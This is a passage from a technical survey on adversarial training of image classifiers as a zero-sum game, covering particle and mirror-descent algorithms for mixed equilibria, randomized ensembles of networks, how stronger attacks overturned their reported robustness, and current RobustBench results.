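where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. For cross-entropy, the factor is about 20 when α = 1/4 and about 520 when α = 0.05. Even in the easier case, to be sure of coming within one percentage point of the lowest adversarial risk, the learner has to bring its cross-entropy within 0.0005 of the minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, the factor is 1 for every distribution. If the lowest adversarial risk is zero, the factor for cross-entropy is 1/log 2, as in the simple upper bound.

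All these guarantees assume a learner that can choose any score function. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* shows that convex surrogates also fail calibration, an input-by-input version of the test, when the learner is limited to linear-type models or one-layer networks. For such learners it makes more sense to compare a classifier with the best one in its own family. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) calls this H-consistency and describes earlier experiments, without an attacker, in which losses that met only this narrower standard did much better than a loss consistent over all classifiers.

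## Algorithms that move particles and weights

The equilibrium theorems show that good measures exist but not how to find them. Standard adversarial training keeps one network and one altered version of each example. Several other algorithms keep many weighted candidates for each player and adjust both the candidates and their weights. Their theory is most complete for a linear payoff and a free attacker.

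### Changing only the weights

In a game with finitely many pure strategies, each player can keep a weight for every strategy and update it after each round by entropic mirror descent. The learner multiplies the weight of θ by exp(−ηV(θ)), where V is its first variation and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The attacker multiplies the weight of z by exp(ηU(z)) and rescales in the same way. If two models have equal weights and V is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, a step with η = 1 changes the weights to 73% and 27%. Freund and Schapire's boosting algorithm reweights its training examples in the same way, with β = exp(−η).

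Hsieh and colleagues extended the method to measures on infinite strategy sets. The learner's update becomes

ν_{t+1}(dθ) ∝ exp(−ηV_t(θ)) ν_t(dθ).

The new measure minimizes ∫ V_t dν plus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from ν_t to ν, so a small η keeps the new measure close to ν_t. After T rounds, the payoff of the two players' average measures is within a constant times 1/√T of the value of the game. A variant called mirror-prox takes a trial step, recomputes the first variations there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. This improves the rate to 1/T, but the rate is still 1/√T if the gradients are noisy.

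In a finite game whose only equilibrium is mixed, the current weights under mirror descent move away from the equilibrium, as Wang and Chizat point out, even though their average over time approaches it.

The guarantee also has two weaknesses. First, a payoff close to the value of the game does not mean that the players are close to an equilibrium. In the circle game, if the learner plays its equilibrium mixture and the attacker always plays 1/8, the payoff equals the game's value of 0, but the learner could reduce its loss to −2 by always playing 3/8. Second, the constant in the rate contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the equilibrium from the starting measures. The equilibrium of the circle game puts all its probability on two points per player, so this divergence, and therefore the bound, is infinite for any start that spreads its probability smoothly.

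A computer can't store a general measure, so Hsieh and colleagues turn the update into a sampling problem. If the learner starts from a uniform measure, the measure's density after several rounds is proportional to exp(−η Σ V_s), where the sum runs over the past rounds. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step, can draw approximate samples from this density. To save memory, they then replace each batch of samples with its mean. Their convergence theorem applies to the exact measures but not to these approximations.

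### Moving the points as well

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues represent each player's measure by a limited number of weighted points, or particles. For the learner, ν = Σ αₖδ_θₖ, where αₖ is the weight of the model θₖ. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw starting points at random for both players and give them equal weights.
2. Move each of the learner's points a short way down the gradient of V, and each of the attacker's points a short way up the gradient of U.
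3. Multiply the learner's weights by exp(−η′V) and the attacker's by exp(η′U), where η′ is a second step size, and rescale each player's weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return each player's average measure over time.

The circle game shows why it helps to update both positions and weights. Against an attacker at 5/8, a learner's point at 3/8 is stuck. If the learner has a second point at 7/8, where its loss is lower by 4, a single weight update with η′ = 1/2 shifts the learner from an even split to 12% on 3/8 and 88% on 7/8. If neither point were exactly at 7/8, reweighting alone could never put weight there, but a nearby point could move to it.

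With many points and short steps, the learner's measure approximately follows the equation

∂ₜν = γ ∇·(ν∇V) − αν(V − F),

where F is the current payoff, and γ and α (without a subscript) are the speeds of movement and reweighting. The first term carries probability downhill. The second makes it grow wherever the loss is below the learner's current average and shrink elsewhere. In the language of geometry, this is a gradient flow for the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao distance, which combines the cost of moving probability with the cost of creating and removing it in place.

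Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that for any ε, the time averages reach a Nikaido-Isoda error of at most ε if the starting measures have some density everywhere and γ/α is small enough. They evaluate the averages at time 1/√(αγ). Halving ε requires reducing γ/α by a factor of at least four.

This theorem gives little information about the value of moving points. By the time the guarantee applies, no point can have travelled farther than √(γ/α) times the steepest slope of the payoff. For γ/α = 0.0001, that is a hundredth of the slope. In the proof, the guarantee comes almost entirely from the reweighting, and the movement is a small disturbance. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge this and report that much faster movement works better in practice.

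Their experiments support moving the points. On random polynomial games played on spheres, reweighting alone did as well as the combined method in low dimensions but much worse in high dimensions. The combined method consistently had the lowest error, and going from 50 to 100 points made little difference. But when they trained mixtures of image generators on CIFAR-10, updating the weights was only slightly better than moving the points with fixed weights.

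### What noise buys and costs

Another way to escape a poor local optimum is to add noise. In the Langevin version of the algorithm, all weights stay equal, and each of the learner's points moves by −η∇V plus a normally distributed random step with variance 2ητ in each coordinate, where τ is the temperature. The attacker's points move up the gradient of U with the same kind of noise.

With many points, the noise has the same effect as changing the payoff to

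F(ν, Q) + τ ∫ ν log ν − τ ∫ Q log Q,

which penalizes each player for concentrating its probability. The changed game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original game has several. At that equilibrium, the learner's density is proportional to exp(−V/τ) and the attacker's to exp(U/τ).

The first drawback is that this is not an equilibrium of the original game. If V has curvature k at its lowest point, the learner's points spread around that point with a variance of about τ/k instead of settling there. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues calculate how low the temperature must be for the error in the original game to be at most ε. Suppose both players choose points on a circle of circumference 1, and the loss ranges from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1. For ε = 0.1, their formula requires τ to be at most about 0.0043.

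The noisy method is also slow at low temperature, because a point needs a long series of lucky random steps to cross a region of high loss. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if the method converges, its limit is the equilibrium of the changed game, but they did not prove that it converges. In *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, Lu (2022) proved exponential convergence when one player moves sufficiently faster than the other. Earlier work had covered only the extreme case where one player moves infinitely faster.

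When the attacker moves faster than the learner, Lu tracks how far the learner's worst-case loss is above its minimum and how much the attacker could still gain against the current learner. A fast attacker keeps this remaining gain small, so the learner is almost descending its true worst-case loss. A weighted sum of the two quantities then decreases exponentially.

The guaranteed rate contains a factor of about exp(−‖f‖/τ), where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of the payoff. At the temperature of 0.0043 from the circle example, this factor is about 10⁻¹⁰¹. The proof also uses a difference in speed that grows exponentially as the temperature falls. These are worst-case bounds, and a particular game may converge much faster, but the theorem gives no useful bound on running time at low temperatures.

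Lu also proves that the method approaches an equilibrium of the original game if the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log t. On this schedule, the temperature after a million units of time is half what it was after 1,000.

### Proximal steps

Even without local optima, small improvements by both players can fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose the learner picks a number s, the attacker picks a number u, and the payoff is su. The equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players take ordinary gradient steps simultaneously with step size η, they move to (s − ηu, u + ηs), which multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps.

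Evaluating the gradients at the new pair instead of the old one fixes this, so that s′ = s − ηu′ and u′ = u + ηs′. The distance then shrinks by the same factor at each step, reaching 1/145 of its initial value after 1,000 steps. This kind of step, called proximal or implicit, requires solving for the new pair, but mirror-prox approximates it well and in this example also reduces the distance to about 1/145.

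Wang and Chizat apply the idea to weighted points. At each step, both players solve a small game whose payoff is the original one plus penalties for changing their weights and for moving their points. They prove that the measures themselves, without averaging, converge exponentially to the equilibrium under these conditions:

- The equilibrium is unique.
- It is sparse, which means that each player uses only finitely many pure strategies.
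- It is non-degenerate. V\* equals the value of the game only at the strategies the learner uses and curves upwards there, and U\* does the reverse for the attacker.
- The payoff has Lipschitz second derivatives, and the strategy sets have no boundary.
- The algorithm starts close enough to the equilibrium.

The circle game meets the first four conditions. In particular, V\* has a curvature of 16π² at both 3/8 and 7/8. In the paper's experiment on this game, the ordinary method did not converge, but mirror-prox converged exponentially. On a game with a random payoff, the ordinary method converged too.

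Under non-degeneracy, curvature pulls the points towards their equilibrium positions. The payoff is linear in the weights, so nothing similar pulls them towards their equilibrium values, and the proof has to rely on the small gain from the proximal step, which is of order η². The weights still have to change, because with 15 points of fixed equal weight, for example, a learner could never put exactly half of its probability on 3/8.

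The proof requires the initial error to be at most a constant times η^(17/4). This is a severe condition, since halving the step size makes the permitted error about 19 times smaller. Wang and Chizat suggest meeting it by first reweighting a large number of fixed points and averaging the results. But the number of fixed points needed grows exponentially with the dimension, which is the problem that moving the points was meant to avoid.

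The theorem covers exact proximal steps. For mirror-prox, Wang and Chizat prove the same result only when each player has exactly as many points as the equilibrium uses. Smoothness also mattered in their experiments. When they trained a two-layer network to maximize its smallest margin, the error fell exponentially towards zero with squared or cubed ReLU activations, but with the ordinary ReLU it eventually oscillated around 0.001.

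### A cloud of altered copies for each example

The algorithm of García Trillos and García Trillos handles pinned attackers and payoffs that are nonlinear in ν, such as the squared loss of a wide network. The algorithm represents the attacker's measure, a coupling π, by a set of altered copies of each clean example. Example zᵢ has weight ωᵢ in the data, and its copies z̃ᵢⱼ have weights ωᵢⱼ that sum to ωᵢ. The learner has neurons θₖ with weights αₖ.

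1. Place several copies of each example at different positions, and choose starting neurons.
2. Compute the current network's output on every copy, and from it the first variations of both players.
3. Move each copy up the gradient of its loss minus its attack cost. If it leaves the permitted set, project it back.
4. Multiply the weight of each copy by the exponential of a small multiple of the same quantity, and rescale the weights within each cloud so that they again add up to ωᵢ.
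5. Move each neuron down the gradient of V, multiply its weight by the exponential of a small negative multiple of V, and rescale the weights of all the neurons together.
6. Return to step 2. At the end, average both measures over time.

Rescaling the weights within each cloud prevents the attacker from moving weight between clean examples. Suppose two clean examples each have weight 1/2, split equally between two copies. The loss minus the cost is 0 and 1 for the copies of the first example, and 3 for both copies of the second. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of this number and rescaling within the clouds gives weights of 0.13 and 0.37 in the first cloud and leaves the second unchanged. If the attacker rescaled all four weights together, the second example would take 92% of the total. In the same way, the free attacker in Wang and Chizat's experiment could put almost no weight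 on one training point.

Step 2 is necessary in every round because the first variations depend on the measures, and with the squared loss V changes even if only the learner moves. In the earlier example of two neurons that output 3 and −1, if the first has weight 3/4, the loss is 1 and V is 6 for the first neuron and −2 for the second. One update with the multiple set to 0.1 reduces the first neuron's weight to 0.57 and the loss to 0.09. If the learner then recomputes V, the next update reduces the loss to 0.004. If it reuses the old values, it overshoots and the loss rises to 0.24.

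### The three convergence theorems

García Trillos and García Trillos analyse the algorithm in continuous time. They assume that the strategy sets are bounded and that the payoff, its first variations and their gradients are bounded and change at limited rates. The squared loss meets these assumptions with sigmoid or squared ReLU neurons, but not with ordinary ReLU neurons.

By their first theorem, the weighted particles converge, over any fixed length of time, to the solution of a limiting equation for the measures as the number of particles grows. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it depends on how one chooses the starting copies. A safe method is to draw the clean examples first and then many copies for each. If one instead drew independent pairs of clean and altered examples from a smooth distribution, each cloud would have only one copy. Rescaling would always return that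 copy to its original weight, so the attacker could never reweight anything.

By the second theorem, for any ε > 0, the time averages of the limiting measures eventually form an approximate equilibrium with a Nikaido-Isoda error of at most ε. The payoff must be convex in ν and concave in π, as it is for a wide network with a convex loss. The learner's initial measure must also have positive density at every permitted θ, and the attacker's must have positive density at every permitted altered version of each clean example.

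Starting the algorithm from a spread-out distribution avoids the infinite divergence that made the earlier bound useless. The proof takes an equilibrium concentrated on a few points, blurs each point over a small ball of radius r, and compares the algorithm with the result. Blurring adds an error proportional to r, but the divergence from the starting distribution is now at most about d log(1/r), where d is the dimension. The bound divides this divergence by the elapsed time, so it becomes negligible in the long run, and r can shrink as time passes.

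The theorem also limits how far particles can move. Let H be the sum of all the step sizes for positions over the run. The theorem requires 4(L + M)²H < ε, where M bounds the sizes of the payoff and its derivatives and L bounds their rates of change. No particle can then travel farther than ε/(4(L + M)) in total. For L + M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.0025. As in the theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the guarantee comes almost entirely from reweighting, so the starting clouds must already contain a particle very close to every attack that might be needed, which for images would take an enormous number of particles.

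The third theorem removes the condition on the attacker's start when the penalty on attacks is large enough. All the copies of an example can then start at the example itself, as in much of standard adversarial training, and move any distance. The learner must still start spread out, and it must move more slowly than the attacker by some factor K, which in the algorithm means several attacker steps for each learner step.

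The theorem assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the attacker's average squared gradient to be at least λ times the gap between its current payoff and the best it could reach. Against a fixed learner, gradient ascent then shrinks this gap exponentially. Because the learner also moves, some gap remains, but its average over time is at most about a constant divided by Kλ. Making the learner ten times slower makes this bound ten times smaller.

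### Why a high price helps

As in the work of Sinha and colleagues, the penalty for moving an example must have a higher curvature than the loss, so that gradient ascent has only one peak to find. Here the penalty for moving an example from z to z̃ is c_a|z − z̃|², which has a curvature of 2c_a. If the loss has a curvature of at most 4 in every direction of the input, any c_a above 2 is enough.

The loss 1 − cos 2x on a line has a curvature of at most 4. Take a clean example at x = 0, where the loss is zero. With c_a = 1, the attacker does best to move the example to about 0.95 or −0.95, where its payoff is 0.42. But the gradient is zero at x = 0, so a copy that starts there never moves, and only a spread-out cloud of copies would reach both peaks. With c_a = 3, leaving the example at 0 is optimal, and every copy moves there wherever it starts. At this c_a, the attacker still moves a clean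 example at 0.3 to about 0.61, which raises its loss from 0.17 to 0.66.

The bound on the curvature must hold for every network the learner may choose. With sigmoid neurons and the squared loss, doubling the size limit on all the weights can multiply the curvature, and therefore the required penalty, by up to 16. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that a large enough penalty always exists for smooth networks with bounded parameters, but they do not calculate it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' objection to the earlier condition applies here too, because such a large penalty may leave the attacker too weak to be of interest.

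Their penalty also applies to changes in the label, which the attacker may alter along with the input. This makes sense in regression, where a label is a number that can change slightly. They note that it is less clear how to penalize changing one class into another in a way that gradient ascent can use.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

García Trillos and García Trillos tested the algorithm on MNIST with two small convolutional networks and four altered copies of each image. They set c_a to 10 and trained for four epochs (passes through the data). Averaging the measures over time would have meant storing every intermediate network, so they either averaged only the weights and kept the latest networks, or kept a limited number of past networks chosen by resampling. The attack in the table takes 20 gradient steps.

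| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of one network | 98.41% | 0.68% |
| Particle algorithm, averaged weights | 96.34% | 62.21% |
| Particle algorithm, resampling | 93.53% | 58.49% |

To test whether the result was near an equilibrium, they trained each player for five more epochs while holding the other fixed. With averaged weights, the loss changed by 0.21% when the attacker kept training and by 1.82% when the learner did. Changes should be small near an equilibrium, but further gradient training cannot rule out a much better strategy elsewhere.

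The experiment is a weak test of the theory. The loss was the average of the two networks' separate losses, so the payoff was linear in ν. The networks used ReLU activations, which the theorems exclude, and two networks are far from the limit of many particles. The step sizes, 0.1/(t + 1), have an infinite sum, but the second theorem requires a small finite one. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with standard adversarial training, so the gain in robustness may have come from training on altered images rather than from the particles and weights.

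### Results since 2024

Later work has mostly studied games with an entropy penalty. In *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropic Mean-Field Min-Max Games*, Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2024) returned to changing only the weights. They proved that the measures themselves converge exponentially, without averaging, when the payoff is convex in the learner's measure and concave in the attacker's. These payoffs include the nonlinear ones of wide networks.

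A short calculation shows why the penalty helps. Let D be the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two equilibrium measures from the players' current ones. Without the penalty, a linear payoff gives no guarantee that D shrinks steadily to zero. With it, D satisfies

dD/dt ≤ −τD,

when reweighting runs at unit speed. At a temperature of 0.0043, D halves in about 160 units of time, whereas Lu's bound for moving points had a factor of 10⁻¹⁰¹. Reweighting can shift probability across a region of high loss without waiting for a point to cross it. But the calculation assumes that both players have a density over their whole strategy sets, which a limited number of fixed points cannot provide in high dimensions.

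Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) use moving particles in *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*. Each player takes noisy steps along a weighted average of its past gradients instead of the latest one, which damps the cycling. Both players can move at the same speed, and the averages of their measures over time converge to the equilibrium of the penalized game. The theory covers convex-concave payoffs and bounds the errors from using finitely many particles and steps. A second algorithm converges without averaging but needs an inner loop to approximate each player's best response.

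Neither paper pins the attacker. The calculation for D would still work for a pinned attacker that rescales its weights within each cloud, because the current and equilibrium couplings give every clean example the same total weight. If the points move, a proof would also have to control each example's separate cloud, and this kind of control caused much of the difficulty in the 2023 analysis.

The plain noisy method, with both players moving at the same speed and no averaging, has been harder to analyse. Wang and Chizat posed its convergence as an open problem in 2024. *Local Exponential Stability of Mean-Field Langevin Descent-Ascent in Wasserstein Space* (2026) partially answers it for linear payoffs and a free attacker, showing that the measures converge exponentially to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty if they start close enough to it. The result does not cover arbitrary starting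 points.

For a pinned attacker and a wide network, the theorems of García Trillos and García Trillos do not show that the final measures converge without averaging, how many particles are enough, or that the method works when neurons move as far as they do in ordinary training. The analysis also assumes that each step uses all the data, whereas real training uses small random batches.

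## What happens when neural networks are trained this way

From 2020 on, several groups tried to make image classifiers more robust by choosing one of several networks at random for each image. The first of these randomized classifiers seemed much more robust than a single network, but most of the advantage disappeared when they were later tested against stronger attacks.

### The first lotteries over networks

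Pinot and colleagues built their lottery from two networks, following their theorem about penalized attacks. They trained the first by standard adversarial training, then altered the training images to fool it and trained the second in the ordinary way on the altered images. They hoped that an attack on one network would fail on the other. In their main experiment, the lottery used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The table gives the results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

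| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, one network | 83% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lottery over two networks | 80% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, one network | 58% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lottery over two networks | 56% | 40% |

The attack took 100 gradient steps, five times as many as in training. Under a second attack, with its budget measured in Euclidean distance, the lottery's lead on CIFAR-10 grew from zero at a budget of 0.4 to 18 percentage points at 0.8.

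Meunier and colleagues trained all the networks of a lottery together. Their algorithm repeatedly picks one network at random, alters a batch of images to fool the current lottery, and takes a gradient step on the chosen network. It occasionally adjusts the lottery's probabilities. With a single network, this is standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, lotteries over two to four ResNet-18 networks were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network, without losing clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks as for one, eight times for three and twelve times for four. Meunier and colleagues ran each setting only twice and kept the better run, and they warned that the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

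In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that needed less computation and had a convergence guarantee. Their algorithm, FRAT (Fully Randomized Adversarial Training), keeps a fixed number of weighted networks and updates both the networks and the weights as the particle algorithms do. The attacker also randomizes. For each image, it draws one of the permitted altered versions with a density proportional to exp(loss/β), where the loss is averaged over all the learner's lotteries so far. If half of the permitted versions cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0, the attacker draws one with the higher loss 73% of the time for β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time for β = 0.1. Drawing a version takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient attack.

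For a suitable β, Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of FRAT approaches a mixed equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to 1/T after time T. The theorem constrains the attacker to keep a separate distribution of altered versions for each image. But it allows the learner a general probability measure over networks, while a real run has only a few networks. Xie and colleagues also reported that FRAT was efficient in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

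### A test that was too weak

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the two-network lottery with several architectures. They tested it against the kind of attack that Pinot and colleagues had used and against one designed for lotteries. The single network in the table is also the lottery's first network. The budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

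| Dataset and architecture | Single network | Lottery, first attack | Lottery, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under the second attack, the lottery was less robust than its first network in every case, including tests on two other architectures and one other dataset.

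The attacker doesn't know which network the learner will draw, so the first attack follows the gradient of the two networks' average loss. But a high average loss does not always mean a high error rate. Suppose an input is at the origin of a plane, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 1. One classifier errs if the first coordinate is above 0.9, the other errs if the second coordinate is above 0.9, and the learner uses each half of the time. The attacker can fool one classifier by moving the input along one axis, which lowers the accuracy to 50%. If the classifiers' scores are the two coordinates minus 0.9, however, the average cross-entropy is highest at about (0.71, 0.71), where neither classifier errs. The measured accuracy under an attack that maximizes the average loss perfectly would therefore be 100%.

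More computation does not fix this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the first attack from ten random points, the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 lottery rose from 61.10% to 62.95%.

A little arithmetic is enough to expose the problem. In their experiments, the best probability for the first network, according to the first attack, was about 0.9. An attacker that ignored the second network and attacked only the first would reduce the first to 45.66%. Even if the second network then made no mistakes, the lottery's accuracy would be at most

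0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 100% = 51.1%.

The first attack left the defence with 61.10% accuracy, so it was weaker than an attack that ignored half of the defence. The original results on CIFAR-10 fail the same check, assuming that the lottery's first network was as robust as the single network in the table. Accuracy under attack could then be at most about 54% for changes of 8/255 per pixel value, but Pinot and colleagues reported 55%. At the largest Euclidean budget, the limit is 48%, and they reported 53%.

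A meaningful test of a lottery must therefore use the lottery's expected accuracy on each altered input instead of a smooth average loss. It must also include alterations aimed at each network separately and at several together. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that their attack finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists, provided that there are two classes, all the classifiers are linear and each is right on the clean input. The average-loss attack does not always find one under these conditions. For deep networks neither attack has a guarantee, so 40.71% is only an upper bound on the lottery's robust accuracy.

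That figure is close to nine tenths of 45.66%, as one would expect if the attacker can fool the second network on nearly every image without weakening its attack on the first. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag explain why such a pair is a bad choice. The second network learns only from images altered to fool the first, so it has no protection against attacks on itself, and its adversarial risk is 100%. The first network's risk is 54.3%. By the test for two classifiers, an even lottery helps only if the attacker can fool each network separately, but not both with the same alteration, on more than 45.7% of the images, which is the difference between the two risks. That would be more than 84% of the images on which the first network is vulnerable, which is unlikely because attacks often transfer between networks.

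Meunier and colleagues avoided this weakness by training every network against attacks on the whole mixture of networks. But they also measured robustness with an attack that uses gradient ascent on a smooth loss, so their one-point gain may be partly an artefact of the test.

### Choosing among existing defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined existing defences and trained no networks jointly. Their method, GaME, measures the accuracy of each defence under each of a list of attacks, using a sample of images, and enters the results in a table. The table defines a finite zero-sum game, and linear programming finds the learner's best lottery over the defences in polynomial time. The defences included adversarially trained networks, networks that first apply a random series of image transformations,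 and networks with architectures very different from the usual ones. A defence may also be a vote among several networks.

Attacks designed for one defence fooled the others only 21.62% of the time on average, which gave reason to expect that a lottery over defences would help. On CIFAR-10, the best single defence had 45% accuracy under the most damaging attack in the study, while the GaME lottery had 63%. The lottery's accuracy on unaltered images was 96.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lottery raised accuracy under attack from 11% to 24.5%.

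In a further version, the defence could refuse to classify an image when its networks disagreed. A refusal counted as a success on an altered image and as a failure on a clean one. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose to 82.31%, but clean accuracy fell to 82.9%. The 82.31% counts refusals as successes, so it isn't comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, which requires the correct label.

The value of such a game is a guarantee only against the attacks in the table. A new attack adds a column, which can lower the value but never raise it. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the drop can be large, using three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept an accuracy of about 87% on images altered to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images altered to fool itself. In a table with only these three attacks, an even lottery would have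 an accuracy of two thirds of 87%, or 58%. The attack designed for lotteries reduced it to 14.88%. Alterations made for one network may rarely fool the others, but an attacker that searches for alterations that fool several networks at once can often find them.

Rathbun and colleagues anticipated this and included attacks that target several defences at once in their table, some of which they developed themselves. That makes the 63% more credible than if they had used only single-network attacks. However, some of these attacks combine the gradients of the different defences, the approach that failed against the two-network lottery, and the table may not include the best attack on the final lottery.

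### The gains that remained

After defeating the earlier lottery, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a better one in 2023. Their algorithm, BARRE, first trains one network adversarially. Each further network starts as a copy of the one before and is trained on images altered to fool the whole lottery, including the new network, so that training also addresses its own weaknesses. At intervals, the algorithm recomputes the best probabilities for drawing each network. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a version of the attack designed for lotteries.

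| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1 |
| Lottery over four networks trained separately | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1 |
| Lottery over four networks trained with BARRE | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1 |
| Average of four networks trained by margin boosting | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4 |

The BARRE lottery is 3.4 percentage points more robust than the single network and about as robust as the averaged ensemble. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the new algorithm, since four networks that differ only in their random starting weights already gain 2.7 points. With five smaller ResNet-20 networks, BARRE raised robustness more, from 41.99% to 47.35%.

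These gains are far smaller than the theory allows. If the best of four networks has an adversarial risk of 51.3%, a lottery over them could in principle have a risk as low as a quarter of that, or an accuracy of 87%. That would happen only if no alteration fooled two of the networks at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge the gap and take it as a sign that better lotteries are possible. It may also mean that networks trained on the same images inevitably share most of their weaknesses.

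### When the learner and attacker chase each other

A single network can also have trouble reaching an equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues tested their result about linear classifiers that cycle on artificial data in which the label is −1 or +1. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.7. Each of 2,000 weak features is normally distributed with a mean of 0.01 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can change every feature by 0.02, which barely affects the strong feature but is twice the size of a weak feature's mean.

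Suppose the learner starts by giving the weak features positive weights, since together they identify the label almost perfectly. The rounds then go as follows.

1. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, so its mean changes from 0.01 to −0.01 times the label.
2. On the altered data, low values now indicate a positive label, so the learner gives the weak features negative weights.
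3. The attacker starts again from the clean data and shifts the features the other way, which moves the mean to 0.03 times the label.
4. The learner returns to positive weights, and the cycle begins again.

In the experiment, the trained classifier was right on all the clean data and wrong on all of it under attack.

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.01, half of its budget, so that the feature's mean is zero for both labels. The learner then gains nothing by giving the feature a nonzero weight, so the classifier relies on the strong feature alone. The attacker gains nothing by deviating either, since changing a feature with zero weight has no effect. Balcan and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium classifier in their model is unique. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker shifts every feature with a nonzero weight as far as it can, which pushes the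 weak features' means past zero and gives the learner a new pattern to fit.

For linear classifiers, but not for deep networks, the worst alteration has a simple formula in terms of the weights. Substituting this formula into the loss and minimizing the result directly avoids the cycle. The learner then takes into account how the attacker will respond to each change in the weights. This method reached 70% accuracy both with and without the attack, which is what the strong feature allows.

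The cycle harms training more when the learner responds more fully in each round. Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With five gradient steps per round, the alternating method had an accuracy of about 20% under attack after ten rounds, while the direct method had about 80%. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost twenty points lower with three. Standard adversarial training computes a new attack before every step, which may be why it usually works in spite of the theorem.

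*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) looks for a similar process in deep networks. It notes that earlier game theory, including that of Balcan and colleagues, covers only simple models and players whose abilities do not change during training. In practice, the learner's step size usually falls at fixed points in training. The paper argues that after such a drop, the network memorizes features that the attacker can overturn, and that this causes robust overfitting. It notes a similarity to the linear model, where the learner also fits features it should ignore. But the theorem does not prove this explanation, because the linear classifier keeps changing, while an overfitted network settles on features that fail on new images.

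### The most robust networks today

The leading networks are not lotteries. Bunzel's survey of July 2026 covers 98 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the newest of them from 2024. The highest accuracy under attack is 75.28%, reached by a WideResNet-94-16 from Amini and colleagues. This is a very large single network with an added technique called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The average for all 98 is 53.44%. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, one of the highest reported figures is 62.12%, for a single large Swin-L network with the same technique. The survey's 30 ImageNet networks average 46.69%.

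Their absence from the top of the list is not by itself evidence against lotteries, since RobustBench accepts only networks that always give the same answer to the same image. The list does include MixedNUTS, which deterministically mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, about 95.2%, so its main benefit is a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

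Size and data have brought much larger improvements than mixing. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a single larger network, trained adversarially, can match the best averaged ensembles with the same amount of computation per image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments with WideResNets of different sizes trained on large sets of artificial images. Robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with network size and the amount of data, and better artificial images reduced the computation needed. Larger networks were generally more robust on ImageNet too.

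The same work found that this growth levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack, well above the current best. Part of the remaining 10% comes from altered images that people also misclassify. Adversarial risk keeps the original label for these images, so a network that agrees with human judgement on them is counted as wrong.

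## What real attackers do that the game leaves out

The robust accuracies in the last section measure performance against an attacker that knows the network, wants any wrong answer and may change each pixel value by a few steps. Real attackers can differ on each of these points. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it can change and what resources it has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that every defence needs a threat model, because without one no experiment could show that the defence fails.

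Some features of real attackers change only the attack set or the attack cost, so the main theorems still apply. Others break a theorem.

| What the attacker does | Change to the game | Effect on the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates images or adds patches | Different attack set | The duality gap stays zero, and the problem still splits by example |
| Pays for each alteration | Finite attack cost | The same, but a lottery may now beat every single model |
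| Pays once to set up the attack | Cost shared by all examples | The problem no longer splits by example |
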